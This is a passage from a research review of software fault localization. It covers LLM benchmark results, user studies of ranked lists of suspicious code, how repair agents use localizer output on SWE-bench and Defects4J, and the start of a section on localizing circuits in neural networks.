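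The models may also have seen the original solutions in training, since the problems were public before July 2024. Daxerer and colleagues therefore rewrote the programs in five ways that preserved their behaviour. They renamed variables, inserted code that never runs, restructured loops and made some programs more than five times as long. In earlier research, such rewriting made language models miss 78% of the faults they had previously found. This time, accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points for Luna 6 and not at all for Sol 6.1. That rules out simple recall of the text, although a model might still recognise the underlying problem.

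Luna 6 lost the most accuracy when the rewriting restructured loops and wrapped conditions in double negatives. In about 70% of its new errors on those programs, it blamed a doubly negated condition, although such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines, so it was mistaking odd-looking code for faulty code. When Daxerer and colleagues encouraged it to run the programs and inspect them in a debugger, its accuracy across all the rewritten programs rose from 96.7% to 98.8%, but it used 27 times as many tokens.

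So current models have almost solved the early benchmarks' task of finding a seeded fault in a short program. Pearson and colleagues' study gives reason to doubt that this carries over to real bugs. The lower figures for real code come from Sepidband and colleagues, who used models from 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models would probably do better.

### Using the list for automatic repair

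A high benchmark score is good evidence that a tool will rank similar faults highly when it has similar tests. How useful that ranking is depends on how it is used. An automatic repair system can try far more places than a person would read, and Pearson and colleagues cite an analysis in which such systems worked best when they considered the top 200 statements. DStar's list is a reasonable starting point for these systems, since its top 200 included a faulty statement for 82% of the bugs. If the repair has to change every faulty statement, the top 200 was sufficient for only 57% of the bugs.

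Sepidband and colleagues measured the effect on repair directly. They put their localization method into Agentless and left the steps that choose lines and write patches unchanged. Given three candidate files, the modified system identified exactly the right functions or classes in 69% of cases, up from 36%, but the number of successful repairs rose by only 12.8%. Finding the right function doesn't help if the system writes the wrong patch. Some successful patches also change different lines from the reference patch, which a localization benchmark would count as an error.

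A wrong location can ruin a repair that the model could otherwise make. *BenchChecker* (2026), which examines whether bug-fixing benchmarks are credible, describes a bug whose reference patch changes one line in a function that looks up the name of a time zone. The model had memorised a patch, but it identified a neighbouring function as the faulty one, and the repair failed.

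## What programmers do with a ranked list

The benchmark scores in the previous section are based on the assumption that programmers read a list in order and recognise the fault when they reach it. Testing this requires experiments with people, which were rare and small for decades. Parnin and Orso estimated in 2011 that user studies of debugging tools over the previous 30 years involved fewer than 100 programmers in total, often working on programs of under 100 lines.

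Most of those studies concerned slicing, which works back from a wrong value. Weiser, who invented slicing, and Lyle saw no improvement when programmers used a slicing tool on a 100-line program. In a second experiment, they used a 25-line program, slices printed on paper and a technique that also drew on passing tests, and programmers found some of the bugs faster. Kusumoto and colleagues tested six students, who showed no significant gain on programs of around 400 lines but were faster on some programs of 25 to 52 lines. These results are discouraging because the gains came only on programs so short that few people need a tool to search them.

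In three later experiments, programmers received ranked lists of suspicious statements. Parnin and Orso found little benefit, another team found none, and a third team found that a good list cut debugging time by more than half.

### Tetris and an XML parser

Parnin and Orso wrote a plugin for Eclipse, a common programming environment, that listed a program's statements in the order Tarantula ranked them and opened a statement in the source code when it was clicked. They gave 24 graduate students two faulty programs and up to 30 minutes for each. In a 2,403-line version of Tetris, square blocks rose up the screen when the player tried to rotate them. NanoXML, a 4,408-line library for reading XML files, wrongly reported that a closing tag didn't match its opening tag. One group had the list for Tetris and only Eclipse's ordinary tools for NanoXML, and the other group had the reverse.

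Parnin and Orso then ran a follow-up with ten new students, who all had the list for both programs. Half of them saw the faults where Tarantula had put them, 7th for Tetris and 83rd for NanoXML. For the other half, Parnin and Orso moved the Tetris fault down to 35th and the NanoXML fault up to 16th. The average times, in minutes and seconds, were:

| Condition | Tetris | NanoXML |
|---|---|---|
| Main study, no list | 14:14 | 22:30 |
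| Main study, with the list | 12:42 | 20:16 |
| Follow-up, original positions (7th and 83rd) | 10:12 | 15:12 |
| Follow-up, altered positions (35th and 16th) | 12:36 | 18:30 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The students with the better-ranked NanoXML fault were actually slower than the others.

Some students did benefit. Among the ten who finished both tasks, the list cut the average time on Tetris from 14:28 to 8:51, a significant difference. Parnin and Orso picked out these high performers afterwards, by their results in the same experiment, so the evidence is weaker than a planned comparison would give. But an earlier pilot with 34 students had also found a significant gain on Tetris. There was no sign that the list helped on NanoXML, the harder task.

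The follow-up is weak evidence that rank doesn't matter. With about five people in each group, it could have detected only a very large effect. Moving the faulty Tetris line in the list also left other clues in place. Four students whose list ranked the fault 35th went to the statement ranked 3rd, which was in the same function as the fault.

In the logs, participants skipped at least one statement in 37% of their moves through the list, and the average jump passed over ten statements. They also reversed direction about ten times each. Many said that they scanned the list for a statement that fitted their own theory of the bug. The students who finished neither task mostly went through the statements one by one. So the least successful participants were the ones who behaved as the EXAM score assumes, though this could be because beginners had no theory to guide their search.

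The list may also have improved the repairs. The Tetris fault was a wrong setting for the number of ways a square piece can face. Several students without the list worked around the setting by changing the rotation code instead of correcting it, but nobody who fixed the fault using the list did this.

### Many students and small programs

*Revisit of automatic debugging via human focus-tracking analysis* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeated the comparison with 207 participants and 17 debugging tasks. It reports that the ranked list tended not to make debugging more efficient and may even have made people slightly worse at detecting faults.

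Their tasks were small. *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2016) reports that the participants were third-year college students looking for artificial faults in seven programs of 17 to 500 lines, with lists based on Ochiai. *Understanding the use of spectrum-based fault localization* (De Souza, Lauretto and colleagues, 2023) adds that the programs were textbook algorithms such as quicksort. It also describes a more mixed result than the overall one. When the fault was among the most suspicious statements, the list helped students locate it but could still slow them down.

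Xie, Liu and colleagues tracked participants' attention. Most participants began with a quick scan of the whole program, and those who scanned only briefly tended to debug inefficiently. They usually just skimmed the listed statements when they reached them later. If people cut the first reading short because they have a list, the list could lose them more time than it saves in a program that fits on a few screens. Xie, Liu and colleagues suggest that the list interfered with the help programmers needed, but the link between short scans and slow debugging doesn't prove this, because weaker students might both scan less and debug more slowly.

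### Professionals and a list that is always right

Xia and colleagues objected that both earlier experiments had used students and small programs. They recruited 36 professional developers, each with three or four years' experience, from two Chinese outsourcing companies. The developers worked on 16 real bugs from Defects4J, in four Java projects of 22,000 to 96,000 lines. Each had about three hours to fix four bugs.

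Xia and colleagues made the ranked lists themselves instead of using a real localization tool. They shuffled the statements that ran during the tests, then placed the faulty ones by hand. Twelve developers got an "accurate" list with the fault in the top five, 12 got a "mediocre" list with the fault between 6th and 10th place, and 12 got no list. The plugin displayed only ten statements, and the developers didn't know which kind of list they had.

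| Result | Accurate list | Mediocre list | No list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful fixes | 47 of 48 (98%) | 45 of 48 (94%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time per successful fix | 11 minutes | 16 minutes | 26 minutes |

All three differences in time were statistically significant. The averages leave out failed attempts, which probably makes the group without a list look faster than it was, since it failed most often. If every failure had taken 45 minutes (each bug's share of the three hours), the averages would be about 12, 18 and 31 minutes.

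In one bug, a statistical function in the Commons Math library gave wrong answers when the number of dimensions was odd, because the code divided one whole number by another and Java discarded the remainder. All three developers with the accurate list fixed it, in about 7, 8 and 16 minutes, while the three without a list failed. One of those three had correctly guessed that the program was losing precision somewhere, but there were too many calculations to check. A developer with the list used a breakpoint to pause the program at the second statement and saw a whole number where there should have been a fraction.

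The result is strong but narrower than it looks. The significance tests appear to treat every fix as independent, although each developer contributed up to four, so they overstate the certainty somewhat. The lists in the study also always included the fault, whereas on Defects4J the real tool DStar puts a faulty statement in the top five for only 30% of bugs. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study tools whose accuracy varies from bug to bug. Developers who use such a tool may start ignoring its lists after several bad ones.

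The other statements on the list were unusual too, because they were a random sample of code that had run, whereas a real tool's wrong answers tend to be statements closely associated with the failure. It isn't obvious which kind is worse. Random statements may be easier to dismiss, but are also less likely to lead someone to the right function, as a neighbouring statement did for four of the programmers debugging Tetris.

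### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between Xia and colleagues and Parnin and Orso disappears when we compare faults ranked at similar positions. The Tetris fault was originally ranked 7th, which would be mediocre in Xia and colleagues' experiment, and that ranking is the one case where Parnin and Orso saw signs of a benefit. The NanoXML fault was ranked 83rd or 16th, both lower than any position Xia and colleagues tested. Xia and colleagues argue that moving a fault from 83rd to 16th makes no difference because people give up on the list before reaching either position.

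In Xia and colleagues' study, 18 of the 24 developers with a list visited the top five statements in order, but only 8 continued in order to the sixth. Several participants in Parnin and Orso's experiment also abandoned the NanoXML list after too many false leads. Xia and colleagues' list had ten entries and Parnin and Orso's was far longer, which may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about whether people follow a list in order.

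De Souza and colleagues tested whether a real tool's ranked list helps when the fault falls outside the top ten. Each of 26 students looked for one bug with a list ranked by Ochiai and another without a list. The bugs were in jsoup, a 10,000-line library for reading web pages, and XStream, which has 17,000 lines. Ochiai ranked the faulty lines 18th and 31st. Even so, 12 students found the bug with the list, compared with 5 without it, a statistically significant difference. Students also averaged 22% less time with the list, but so few succeeded without it that this difference could easily be chance.

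The list probably helped by leading people to the right area. De Souza and colleagues gave about half of the participants a list of methods instead of lines, and the faulty methods ranked 5th and 1st. Seven of the 14 people with the method list found the bug, compared with 5 of the 12 with the line list, a difference too small to mean much. But 18 of the 26 participants correctly named the faulty method with either kind of list, compared with 8 without one.

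| Experiment | Participants | Program size (lines) | Position of the fault | Faster with the list? | More faults found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parnin and Orso | 24 students, then 10 | 2,403 and 4,408 | 7th and 83rd, then 35th and 16th | only high performers, on Tetris | not compared |
| Xie, Liu and colleagues | 207 students | 17 to 500 | varied | no | mixed |
| Xia and colleagues | 36 professionals | 22,000 to 96,000 | 1st to 5th, or 6th to 10th | yes | yes |
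| de Souza and colleagues | 26 students | 10,000 and 17,000 | 18th and 31st | not significantly | yes |

Program size fits the pattern in this table better than the number or type of participants. The largest experiment found the least benefit, so the negative results don't all come from small samples. Students can benefit too, as those in de Souza and colleagues' study did. But the four combinations of people and programs differ in several ways at once, and nobody has tested students and professionals on the same bugs, or the same people on short and long programs.

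Program size would also explain why a list's accuracy affects its usefulness in some experiments but hardly matters in others. In a 17-line program, even a perfect list saves almost no searching. In 96,000 lines of unfamiliar code, a list that narrows the search to one method helps a lot, even if the exact line is further down the list. De Souza and colleagues' participants mostly went straight to the list, without the first scan that Xie, Liu and colleagues observed, presumably because hundreds of files are too many to scan.

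How much a ranked list helps also depends on what other clues programmers have. Parnin and Orso's students had a written description of each failure. For NanoXML they also had a stack trace, the record of which functions were running when the program stopped, and this gave them a starting point without the list. They had nothing similar for Tetris. Xia and colleagues withheld the bug descriptions, so their developers had only the tests besides the list, and the list helped them more.

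De Souza and colleagues describe a related experiment in which Wang, Parnin and Orso gave 58 people lists of files ranked by their similarity to a bug report. When the faulty file came first, the list helped more if the report didn't mention parts of the program. This fits the idea that a list is most useful to people who have little other information about the bug.

A ranked list probably helps programmers when the code is too large to read, other clues are scarce and the top few entries lead to the right area. In Xia and colleagues' study, one group took 11 minutes and another took 16, and the only difference between them was the fault's position in the list. This is the best evidence that accuracy still matters within the top ten.

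### Seeing the faulty line and missing the fault

Ranking the faulty statement first saves little time if the programmer doesn't recognise the fault. Parnin and Orso used the logs from their main study to test the assumption of "perfect bug understanding", that programmers recognise a fault when they see the faulty statement. Of the ten students who clicked on the faulty statement in the list, only one then stopped using the tool. The other nine spent another ten minutes on average, or 61% of their total time, inspecting statements.

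Some of the nine may have suspected the right line and been checking the alternatives, so the figure doesn't mean that they had all missed it. De Souza and colleagues' data are clearer on this. Their 26 participants did two tasks each, 52 in total:

| Clicked on the faulty line? | Found the bug | Didn't find it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 17 | 8 |
| No | 0 | 27 |

Programmers had to reach the faulty line to succeed, but about a third of the attempts that reached it still failed. Each of the two faults was a mistake in a single comparison, such as "equal to" instead of "not equal to", so there was little code to understand at that line. A top-N score would count all 25 attempts that reached the line as successes.

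Clicks are a crude measure of where someone is looking. *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs* (Smith, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) used an eye tracker instead. In the study, 21 programmers were asked to find up to eight memory bugs, such as writing past the end of a block of memory or failing to release it, in three real programs. The largest, the security library OpenSSL, has about 1.4 million lines. The participants had bug reports and could ask GPT-4o questions, but they had no ranked list and couldn't run the programs.

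Participants who failed to find a bug still looked at the faulty line, without recognising the fault. Successful participants spent longer on that line or came back to it, and generally reread more code. People linger on a line once they suspect it, so this doesn't show that looking at a line for longer reveals the fault. Smith and colleagues' participants also lacked the values that a running program would have shown them, which were what revealed a fault like the one in Commons Math.

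Benchmarks measure only the work of reaching the fault, but in all these experiments much of the work came after that. The developers in Li and Coblenz's study searched for faults and made sense of them at the same time, and a list of locations directly helps only with the searching. Recognising the fault would be harder with a list of neurons, because people can't read neurons the way they read code.

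### What programmers wanted from the tools

Most people in these experiments used the list as a set of places to start. In Xia and colleagues' study, 23 of the 24 developers with a list followed much the same routine. They put breakpoints on the first few statements, ran the failing test and checked the variables at each pause. If nothing looked wrong, they tried more statements from the list, and if that failed too, they stopped trusting it and went back to ordinary debugging. One developer compared the list with their own list of suspects and began with the statements that appeared on both.

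The students in Parnin and Orso's study asked for the tool to show the variables' values beside each statement, the name of the method it belonged to and the tests that had run it. Many also wanted to know why a statement was on the list. Sorting by suspiciousness puts unrelated lines next to each other, so a reader going down the list loses track of what the program was doing.

Letting people search the list might also help. The NanoXML fault ranked 83rd, but filtering for "colon" or "prefix", words suggested by the error message, would have brought it into the top five. The students knew something about the failure that Tarantula's counts didn't contain, but so many statements were hard to search by eye.

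More than ten years later, participants in De Souza and colleagues' study made similar requests, asking for reasons, suspicious variables, links to the failed tests and suggested fixes. They also looked at very little of the list. The median was six different entries, and 23 of the 26 participants looked at no more than 20. Only three followed the ranking as far as the fourth entry.

In a survey by Kochhar and colleagues, 386 practitioners from more than 30 countries had high expectations of localization tools, according to *Revisiting the Practical Use of Automated Software Fault Localization Techniques* (Ang, Perez and colleagues, 2017). About 74% would consider a tool successful if the faulty element was in the top five. They preferred a list of methods to a list of statements, and most said they would adopt a tool that was accurate and efficient enough. The five-entry threshold matches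 what the developers Xia and colleagues studied did when given a list, which makes the survey answer more believable.

Programmers saying that a tool is useful is weaker evidence than their finding the bug with it. In de Souza and colleagues' study, 21 of the 26 participants agreed that the list was useful overall, but only 12 had found the bug with it. Some of the others may have been right that the list took them closer to the bug, but they may also have been polite or impressed by the coloured code.

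*How Helpful Are Automated Debugging Tools?* argues that researchers should stop trying to locate bugs and instead help developers understand them, though it acknowledges that nobody can measure understanding directly. A fault's position in a list is easy to measure, which may be one reason so many researchers kept trying to improve it. Ang and colleagues reviewed the response to Parnin and Orso's paper six years later and found that researchers had begun to report absolute positions instead of percentages, as the paper had recommended. Several had also built tools that explained their results, but almost none had tested them on users.

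### Showing values and answering questions

Whyline, a debugging tool by Ko and Myers, lets a user click on part of a program's display and pick a question about it, such as why a rectangle is blue. Whyline shows the statements responsible, and the user can ask further questions about those. It uses slicing, but the user gets an answer to one question at a time instead of a large set of statements. Parnin and Orso report that when 20 people tried to find two real bugs in ArgoUML, a program of 150,000 lines, those with Whyline finished twice as fast as those with an ordinary debugger.

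Later tools also take information from the programmer. In *Feedback-based debugging*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2017) had users comment on individual steps of a recorded run, and used the comments to suggest where to look next. In a test with 16 people, their method took 55.8% less time than Whyline. De Souza and colleagues describe another tool that shows programmers a suspicious method call with its inputs and output, and has them judge whether the output is right. All 24 people who tried it found their bugs, and they were faster than without it.

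*Show Me Why It's Correct* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies a later stage of debugging, when an automatic repair tool has already proposed many patches. A patch can pass every test and still be wrong. One example is a statistical function in Commons Math that multiplies two sample sizes, 1,500 by 1,500, and stores the answer as an ordinary integer, which can hold at most about 2.1 billion. The next step multiplies this by 3,001, which should give about 6.8 billion, but the result exceeds the limit and turns negative. The program then tries to take its square root.

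The repair tool produced 33 patches that passed the tests. A correct one stores the first product in a number type that can hold much larger values. Another patch wrongly replaces the second sample size with 4, and passes only because the answer is then small enough. A programmer comparing the two has to work out how each affects the rest of the calculation.

Wang and colleagues' tool, iFix, runs the program with each patch and displays the results in a table, with a row for each variable or expression and a column for the original program and each patch. Colours mark the values that differ. In the Commons Math example, the user can see the negative number and trace it back to the multiplication. iFix also groups similar patches, so the user starts with a few varied examples.

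They compared iFix with reading the patches unaided and with InPaFer, an earlier tool that asks the user questions and discards the patches that don't fit the answers. Each of 28 participants fixed three of four real bugs, one in each condition, with 20 minutes per bug:

| Condition | Chose a correct patch | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the patches unaided | 20 of 28 | 11.75 minutes |
| InPaFer | 26 of 28 | 11.13 minutes |
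| iFix | 28 of 28 | 7.51 minutes |

InPaFer's questions include what the faulty method should return, and a user may have to work through the calculation to answer. Even after people had answered every question, an average of 8.5 patches per bug remained. With iFix, 27 of the 28 participants never opened the debugger, apparently because the table already showed the values they would have looked for there. This supports what Parnin and Orso's students had asked for, although iFix's grouping of patches may account for some of the gain.

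These results are encouraging but not directly comparable with those for ranked lists. Ko and Myers, Lin and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all tested their own tools, in studies of 16 to 28 participants. Wang and colleagues' participants also chose from a set that always included a correct patch, an advantage similar to Xia and colleagues' guarantee that the fault was in the top ten. In practice, the patches a repair tool produces may all be wrong. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Eladawy and colleagues in which people given a plausible but wrong patch had a success rate 65% lower than people given no patch.

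## What repair agents do with a ranked list

If ranked lists often gave programmers little help because people skip entries and lose patience, a user without those habits should benefit more. One way to test this is with repair agents, which are language models that search a code repository, edit it and run tests by themselves. The list is part of their instructions, so they process every entry.

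Agents also seem to do a lot of searching that a ranked list could save. *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) found that agents working on real bug reports spent 48% of their steps locating the fault before they wrote a first patch.

### Six localizers and three models

In *From Finding to Fixing* (October 2026), Shi, Yang and Chen gave repair agents the output of six recent localization tools built on language models. LocAgent, CoSIL and OrcaLoca start from a written bug report, so Shi and colleagues ran them on the 500 reports in SWE-bench Verified. AutoFL, SoapFL and FlexFL start from a failing test and ran on 854 bugs from Defects4J.

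The agents used three fairly cheap models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each agent tried every bug once without a list and once with each of the three lists for that benchmark, for a total of 16,248 runs. The instructions described the listed places as suspicious, but the agent could read and edit any other code.

The share of bugs repaired fell in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and localizer, by up to 4.45 percentage points. It rose only for Gemini with CoSIL, by 0.40 points. Two of the falls were statistically significant on their own, but neither remained so after a correction for the 18 comparisons.

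Performance fell in 17 of 18 comparisons, which suggests that the lists brought no general benefit but doesn't prove that they did harm. The three lists for each model and benchmark share a single baseline, so one lucky run without a list would make all three look bad.

The ranked lists may still have changed the outcome for particular bugs. With LocAgent's list, Luna repaired 16 bugs that it had failed to repair without a list, but failed to repair 23 that it had repaired without one. Shi and colleagues ran each agent only once per setting, though, so some of these reversals would probably have happened if they had rerun the agent in the same setting.

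### Why accurate lists added little

In 88.6% to 99.4% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, agents without a list opened a file that the reference patch changes. With a list, the range was 87.1% to 99.6%. Agents with a list reached such a file sooner in all 18 settings, by 0.1 to 2 steps on average. By contrast, most of de Souza and colleagues' students couldn't name the faulty method without a list, so the list solved a problem for them that the agents mostly didn't have.

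A repair agent can open the right file and still fail to fix the issue. Luna did this on at least a quarter of the SWE-bench issues, since it opened the right file for 99% of them but repaired 73.4%.

The accurate lists also tended to be for bugs that the agents could already repair. In all 18 settings, agents without a list did better on the bugs for which the localizer's first entry was correct than on those it missed entirely. Two of the settings show the pattern:

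| Setting | Localizer's list | Bugs | Repaired without the list | Repaired with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, AutoFL, Defects4J | first entry correct | 538 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Luna, AutoFL, Defects4J | nothing correct | 216 | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| Gemini, LocAgent, SWE-bench Verified | first entry correct | 292 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Gemini, LocAgent, SWE-bench Verified | nothing correct | 162 | 46.9% | 41.4% |

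The second-to-last column shows that good lists added nothing to Luna's repair rate. The last column alone could suggest a large gain, because Luna repaired 79% of bugs with a good list and 63% with a bad one.

A likely reason is that localizers and agents rely on the same clues. An error message that names a function helps both. In each setting, the localizer also seems to have used the same language model as the agent, so the agent would often have worked out what was in a correct list anyway.

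A bad list could lower the repair rate by more than a good list raised it. When the first entry was correct, the rate changed by between −2.6 and +1.7 points. Luna's rate fell by 12.3 points on bugs where OrcaLoca's list missed the fault, and by 13.2 points where FlexFL listed a correct location but not first. These are the largest drops among many groups of only about 100 bugs each, so the typical drop is probably smaller.

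### How agents respond to a wrong list

Shi and colleagues call a list completely misleading if none of its files appears in the reference patch. Each setting had between 7 and 206 such lists. Depending on the setting, agents began with a listed file in 34.5% to 100% of these cases. Between 34.8% and 95.9% of those agents later reached the right file, and the share exceeded half in 13 of the 18 settings.

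Recovery depended heavily on the model. On Defects4J, Luna and DeepSeek recovered more than 80% of the time with every localizer, while Gemini recovered less than half the time. For one bug in Mockito, a Java testing library, the agent followed a chain of function calls from the listed code to the statement that made the assignment. The developers Xia and colleagues studied also moved on when the first few entries didn't help.

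Shi and colleagues also read 40 runs in which the list contained no correct location. In 17, the agent made its main edit outside the code the list recommended, and 13 of those repairs passed the benchmark's tests. In the other 23, the agent made its main edit in the recommended code. Nine of those repairs passed too, although the benchmark counts that code as the wrong place.

### More than one place to repair a bug

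A bug often has several workable repairs. Shi and colleagues took every case in which the same model had repaired the same bug at least twice, under different settings, and compared the patches:

| Successful patches for the same bug | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|
| Cases compared | 1,095 | 1,851 |
| Changed different lines | 39.3% | 44.7% |
| Changed different files | 11.6% | 9.9% |

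A benchmark that accepts only the reference patch's lines will therefore mark some useful suggestions as errors. The figures for lines may exaggerate the problem, since two patches can change neighbouring lines and do the same thing, and some patches may be wrong despite passing the tests. The figures for files, about 10%, are stronger evidence, and they suggest that a few of the "completely misleading" lists contained a place where a repair would have worked.

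Some repairs don't fit a ranked list of methods. In 8.2% of the SWE-bench Verified issues, the reference patch changes nothing inside an existing method. It might, for example, add a new method or change a setting for a whole class.

### The cost of making the list

An agent that reaches the relevant code sooner should need less computation. The lists did reduce the number of tokens used during repair in 16 of the 18 settings, by up to 31.3%. But the localizers used tokens too, and once Shi and colleagues included these, the total rose in 13 settings. The average figures per bug for four of the settings were:

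| Setting | Repair without a list | Repair with a list | Repair plus localization | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, OrcaLoca, SWE-bench Verified | 138,700 | 129,600 | 318,700 | +130% |
| Gemini, LocAgent, SWE-bench Verified | 573,900 | 402,100 | 819,400 | +43% |
| Luna, AutoFL, Defects4J | 129,400 | 110,700 | 130,200 | +1% |
| DeepSeek, LocAgent, SWE-bench Verified | 1,500,000 | 1,030,000 | 1,260,000 | −16% |

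Luna used so few tokens on searching that no ranked list could save many, and its total token use rose with all six localizers. DeepSeek used about ten times as many tokens on the same issues, so a list could save more.

### Telling the agent where and why

Current localizers make mistakes, so Shi and colleagues also tested how much perfect information would help. They gave Luna the files that the reference patch changed, the functions or classes it changed, a description of the bug's cause, or both the functions and the cause. Another agent wrote the descriptions after seeing the reference patch, with instructions not to mention locations or fixes.

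They repeated the test on SWE-bench Verified with the bug reports rewritten to remove direct clues about the bug's location. They also used SWE-bench Multimodal, which includes images in its bug reports, and SWE-bench Pro, whose bugs need larger repairs, changing 3.85 files on average compared with 1.25 in SWE-bench Verified.

| Information given to Luna | SWE-bench Verified | Verified, fewer clues | Multimodal | Pro |
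|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 73.4% | 68.4% | 33.3% | 50.2% |
| + correct files | 74.2% | 72.4% | 34.6% | 52.0% |
| + correct functions or classes | 76.2% | 73.0% | 35.2% | 53.8% |
| + cause | 77.8% | 75.4% | 40.0% | 52.9% |
| + correct functions or classes, and cause | 80.0% | 81.4% | 42.1% | 52.9% |

On SWE-bench Verified, giving the repair agent the correct functions or classes added 2.8 points, giving it the cause added 4.4, and giving it both added 6.6. When the bug report had fewer clues, the gains rose to 4.6, 7.0 and 13.0 points. A perfect localizer would therefore be most useful to someone with a vague bug report. Similarly, Parnin and Orso's list seemed to help students more with Tetris, where they had no stack trace.

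On Pro, supplying the cause as well as the location brought no further gain. That set has only 221 bugs, so the difference between 52.9% and 53.8% is two bugs. With the location and cause supplied, Luna's rate was 81.4% on the reports with fewer clues and 80.0% on the originals. Removing clues is unlikely to have helped, so this difference gives a rough idea of how much chance affects the rates in the table.

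Knowing a bug's cause helps agents more than knowing its location, but the comparison isn't entirely fair to localizers, because an accurate explanation of a bug often implies the fix without stating it. Still, other evidence suggests that agents need more than a location. *Failure as a Process*, a study of command-line coding agents, reports that repeatedly fixing the wrong cause accounted for 39% of their wasted execution. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) found that removing suggested fixes from bug reports significantly lowered agents' success, and that removing location cues as well lowered it most.

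### Models that cannot search for themselves

The value of a location looks very different when the model can't explore the code. In *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026) gave GPT-5-mini the bug reports from SWE-bench Verified and asked for one patch each, without tools or search. They took the correct locations from the reference patches and tried 61 combinations of files, functions and lines.

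The model repaired 3.6% of the bugs with no files and 56.2% with the correct files. This difference is weak evidence of a ranking's value, because without the files the model had to patch code it couldn't see, whereas an agent can open the files itself. The same limitation may explain why better localization helped Agentless in the earlier work by Sepidband and colleagues, since Agentless works in fixed stages and its repair stage can't search for other files.

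More precise locations made much less difference. Naming the faulty functions and classes raised the repair rate from 56.2% to 59.0%. Marking the exact lines instead raised it to 56.4%, one more bug out of 500. Across 12 pairs of otherwise identical set-ups, marking the exact lines changed the number of repairs by −12 to +9, and the changes added up to zero. The best combination, at 63.4%, marked the exact lines but also included related files and functions chosen by a language model.

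Extra code sometimes led GPT-5-mini to write the wrong fix in the right place. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, calculated the distance between the points (2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) as 1 instead of √5 because it ignored the third coordinate. When GPT-5-mini saw only the faulty function, it correctly treated the missing coordinate as zero. When it also saw related geometry functions, it edited the same lines but made the library reject points with different numbers of coordinates. Both patches would get the same localization score.

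### A targeted edit or a fresh attempt

When a localized repair succeeds, a second attempt might have worked without the localization. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, tested this on short programs that language models had written incorrectly. A model either rewrote the lines that Ochiai ranked as most suspicious, rewrote the same number of randomly chosen lines, or solved the problem again without seeing the failed program.

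About 4% of attempts at the suspicious lines succeeded, compared with 1% of attempts at random lines and 10% of fresh attempts. The advantage over random lines was not significant for any single model, so Jha calls it suggestive. In almost half of the targeted attempts, the model restored the lines Jha had removed.

The visible tests gave Ochiai a usable ranking for only 9% of the 488 failed programs, and 212 of the programs passed every visible test. Jha's main comparison therefore used extra tests that a real user wouldn't have. The result also applies only to code short enough to rewrite from scratch, which excludes a repository of 100,000 lines.

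### Where localizers help most

Two other studies of SWE-bench Verified found gains. In *Loc2Repair*, Al Awad and Ivanov (2026) gave three agents lists of files predicted by two small language models. Across the three agents, the share of issues repaired rose from 44.7% to about 49% with either model's predictions, and to 52.4% with the correct files. The models ranked a correct file first only 61% to 65% of the time.

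These gains are hard to reconcile with the 0.8 points that Luna gained from the correct files. Al Awad and Ivanov's agents were weaker than Luna, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini repaired only 58% of the same issues in Shi and colleagues' study and no list raised that by more than 0.4 points. The time limit may matter more. Al Awad and Ivanov stopped each run after 30 minutes and counted it as a failure if it had produced no valid patch. Runs without a list averaged 11 to 16 minutes, so a list could have helped some of the slower runs finish by shortening the search. Shi and colleagues' agents used, on average, fewer than 50 of the 250 steps they were allowed.

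The best case for localizers is Tamoyan and colleagues' SHERLOC, which provides a diagnosis with each location. For example, Django, a framework for building websites, wrongly rejected a sort order that worked when the program ran. SHERLOC pointed to two lines in the code that checks sort orders, reported that the check failed to recognise one kind of database condition, and suggested how to extend the check.

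Tamoyan and colleagues gave these findings to five models in two agent frameworks. On average, the share of issues repaired rose by 4.39 points. Some of the weaker models gained 8 to 12 points, but MiniMax-M2.5 lost 4 to 5. Findings from a different bug had little effect, so the agents benefited from the content of the findings and not just from having a hint.

SHERLOC seems to help partly because it locates faults more accurately than the agents that use its findings. The first file it named was correct for 88% of the issues, compared with 56% for one of the models that gained most. When Tamoyan and colleagues replaced the large model behind SHERLOC with a much smaller one, its findings no longer helped an agent that was about as small. That fits Shi and colleagues' results, though Al Awad and Ivanov's small localizers did help larger models.

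The diagnosis also affected repair. In one setting where Tamoyan and colleagues removed parts of the findings one at a time, repairs fell most without the suggested solution. In another setting, good findings raised the repair rate from 74.8% to 80.4%, but poor ones lowered it from 38.5% to 31.3%. They sorted good findings from poor ones using a language model that had seen the reference patch, which nobody would have when fixing a new bug.

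SHERLOC can also save more tokens than it uses. For one large model, it cut the tokens used for searching from 188,900 to 64,600 per issue without changing the repair rate. SHERLOC's own searches averaged between 21,000 and 35,000 tokens, depending on the issue's difficulty.

Location can matter more outside code repair, where the source of an error is harder to find. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested whether agents operating ordinary computer applications could recover from an earlier mistake, often in an application no longer on the screen. They recovered in 102 cases unaided, in 145 when told that something had gone wrong, and in 226 when also told where. When given the location, 93% of them returned to the right point, up from 39%, but the damage was no easier to undo once they got there.

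## Whether a located component is the right place to repair

Repair agents gained little from being told the names of the correct files, mostly because they could find the files themselves. Repairing a neural network raises another problem, because the components responsible for a behaviour may not be the best ones to change.

To test whether a tool finds where a network computes a behaviour, researchers can compare its ranking of components with the right answer in a network whose workings they already know. To test whether it finds a good place for a repair, they can edit the top-ranked components and see whether the behaviour changes as intended. A ranking can pass either test and fail the other. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for running both kinds of test on the same circuit, or set of connected components.

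### Networks with a known circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit for a task in an ordinary language model, so researchers have built networks whose circuits they chose. The tool Tracr translates a short algorithm into a network's weights, so every component's function is known in advance. But most of the resulting weights and activations are zero, which makes these networks very different from trained ones.

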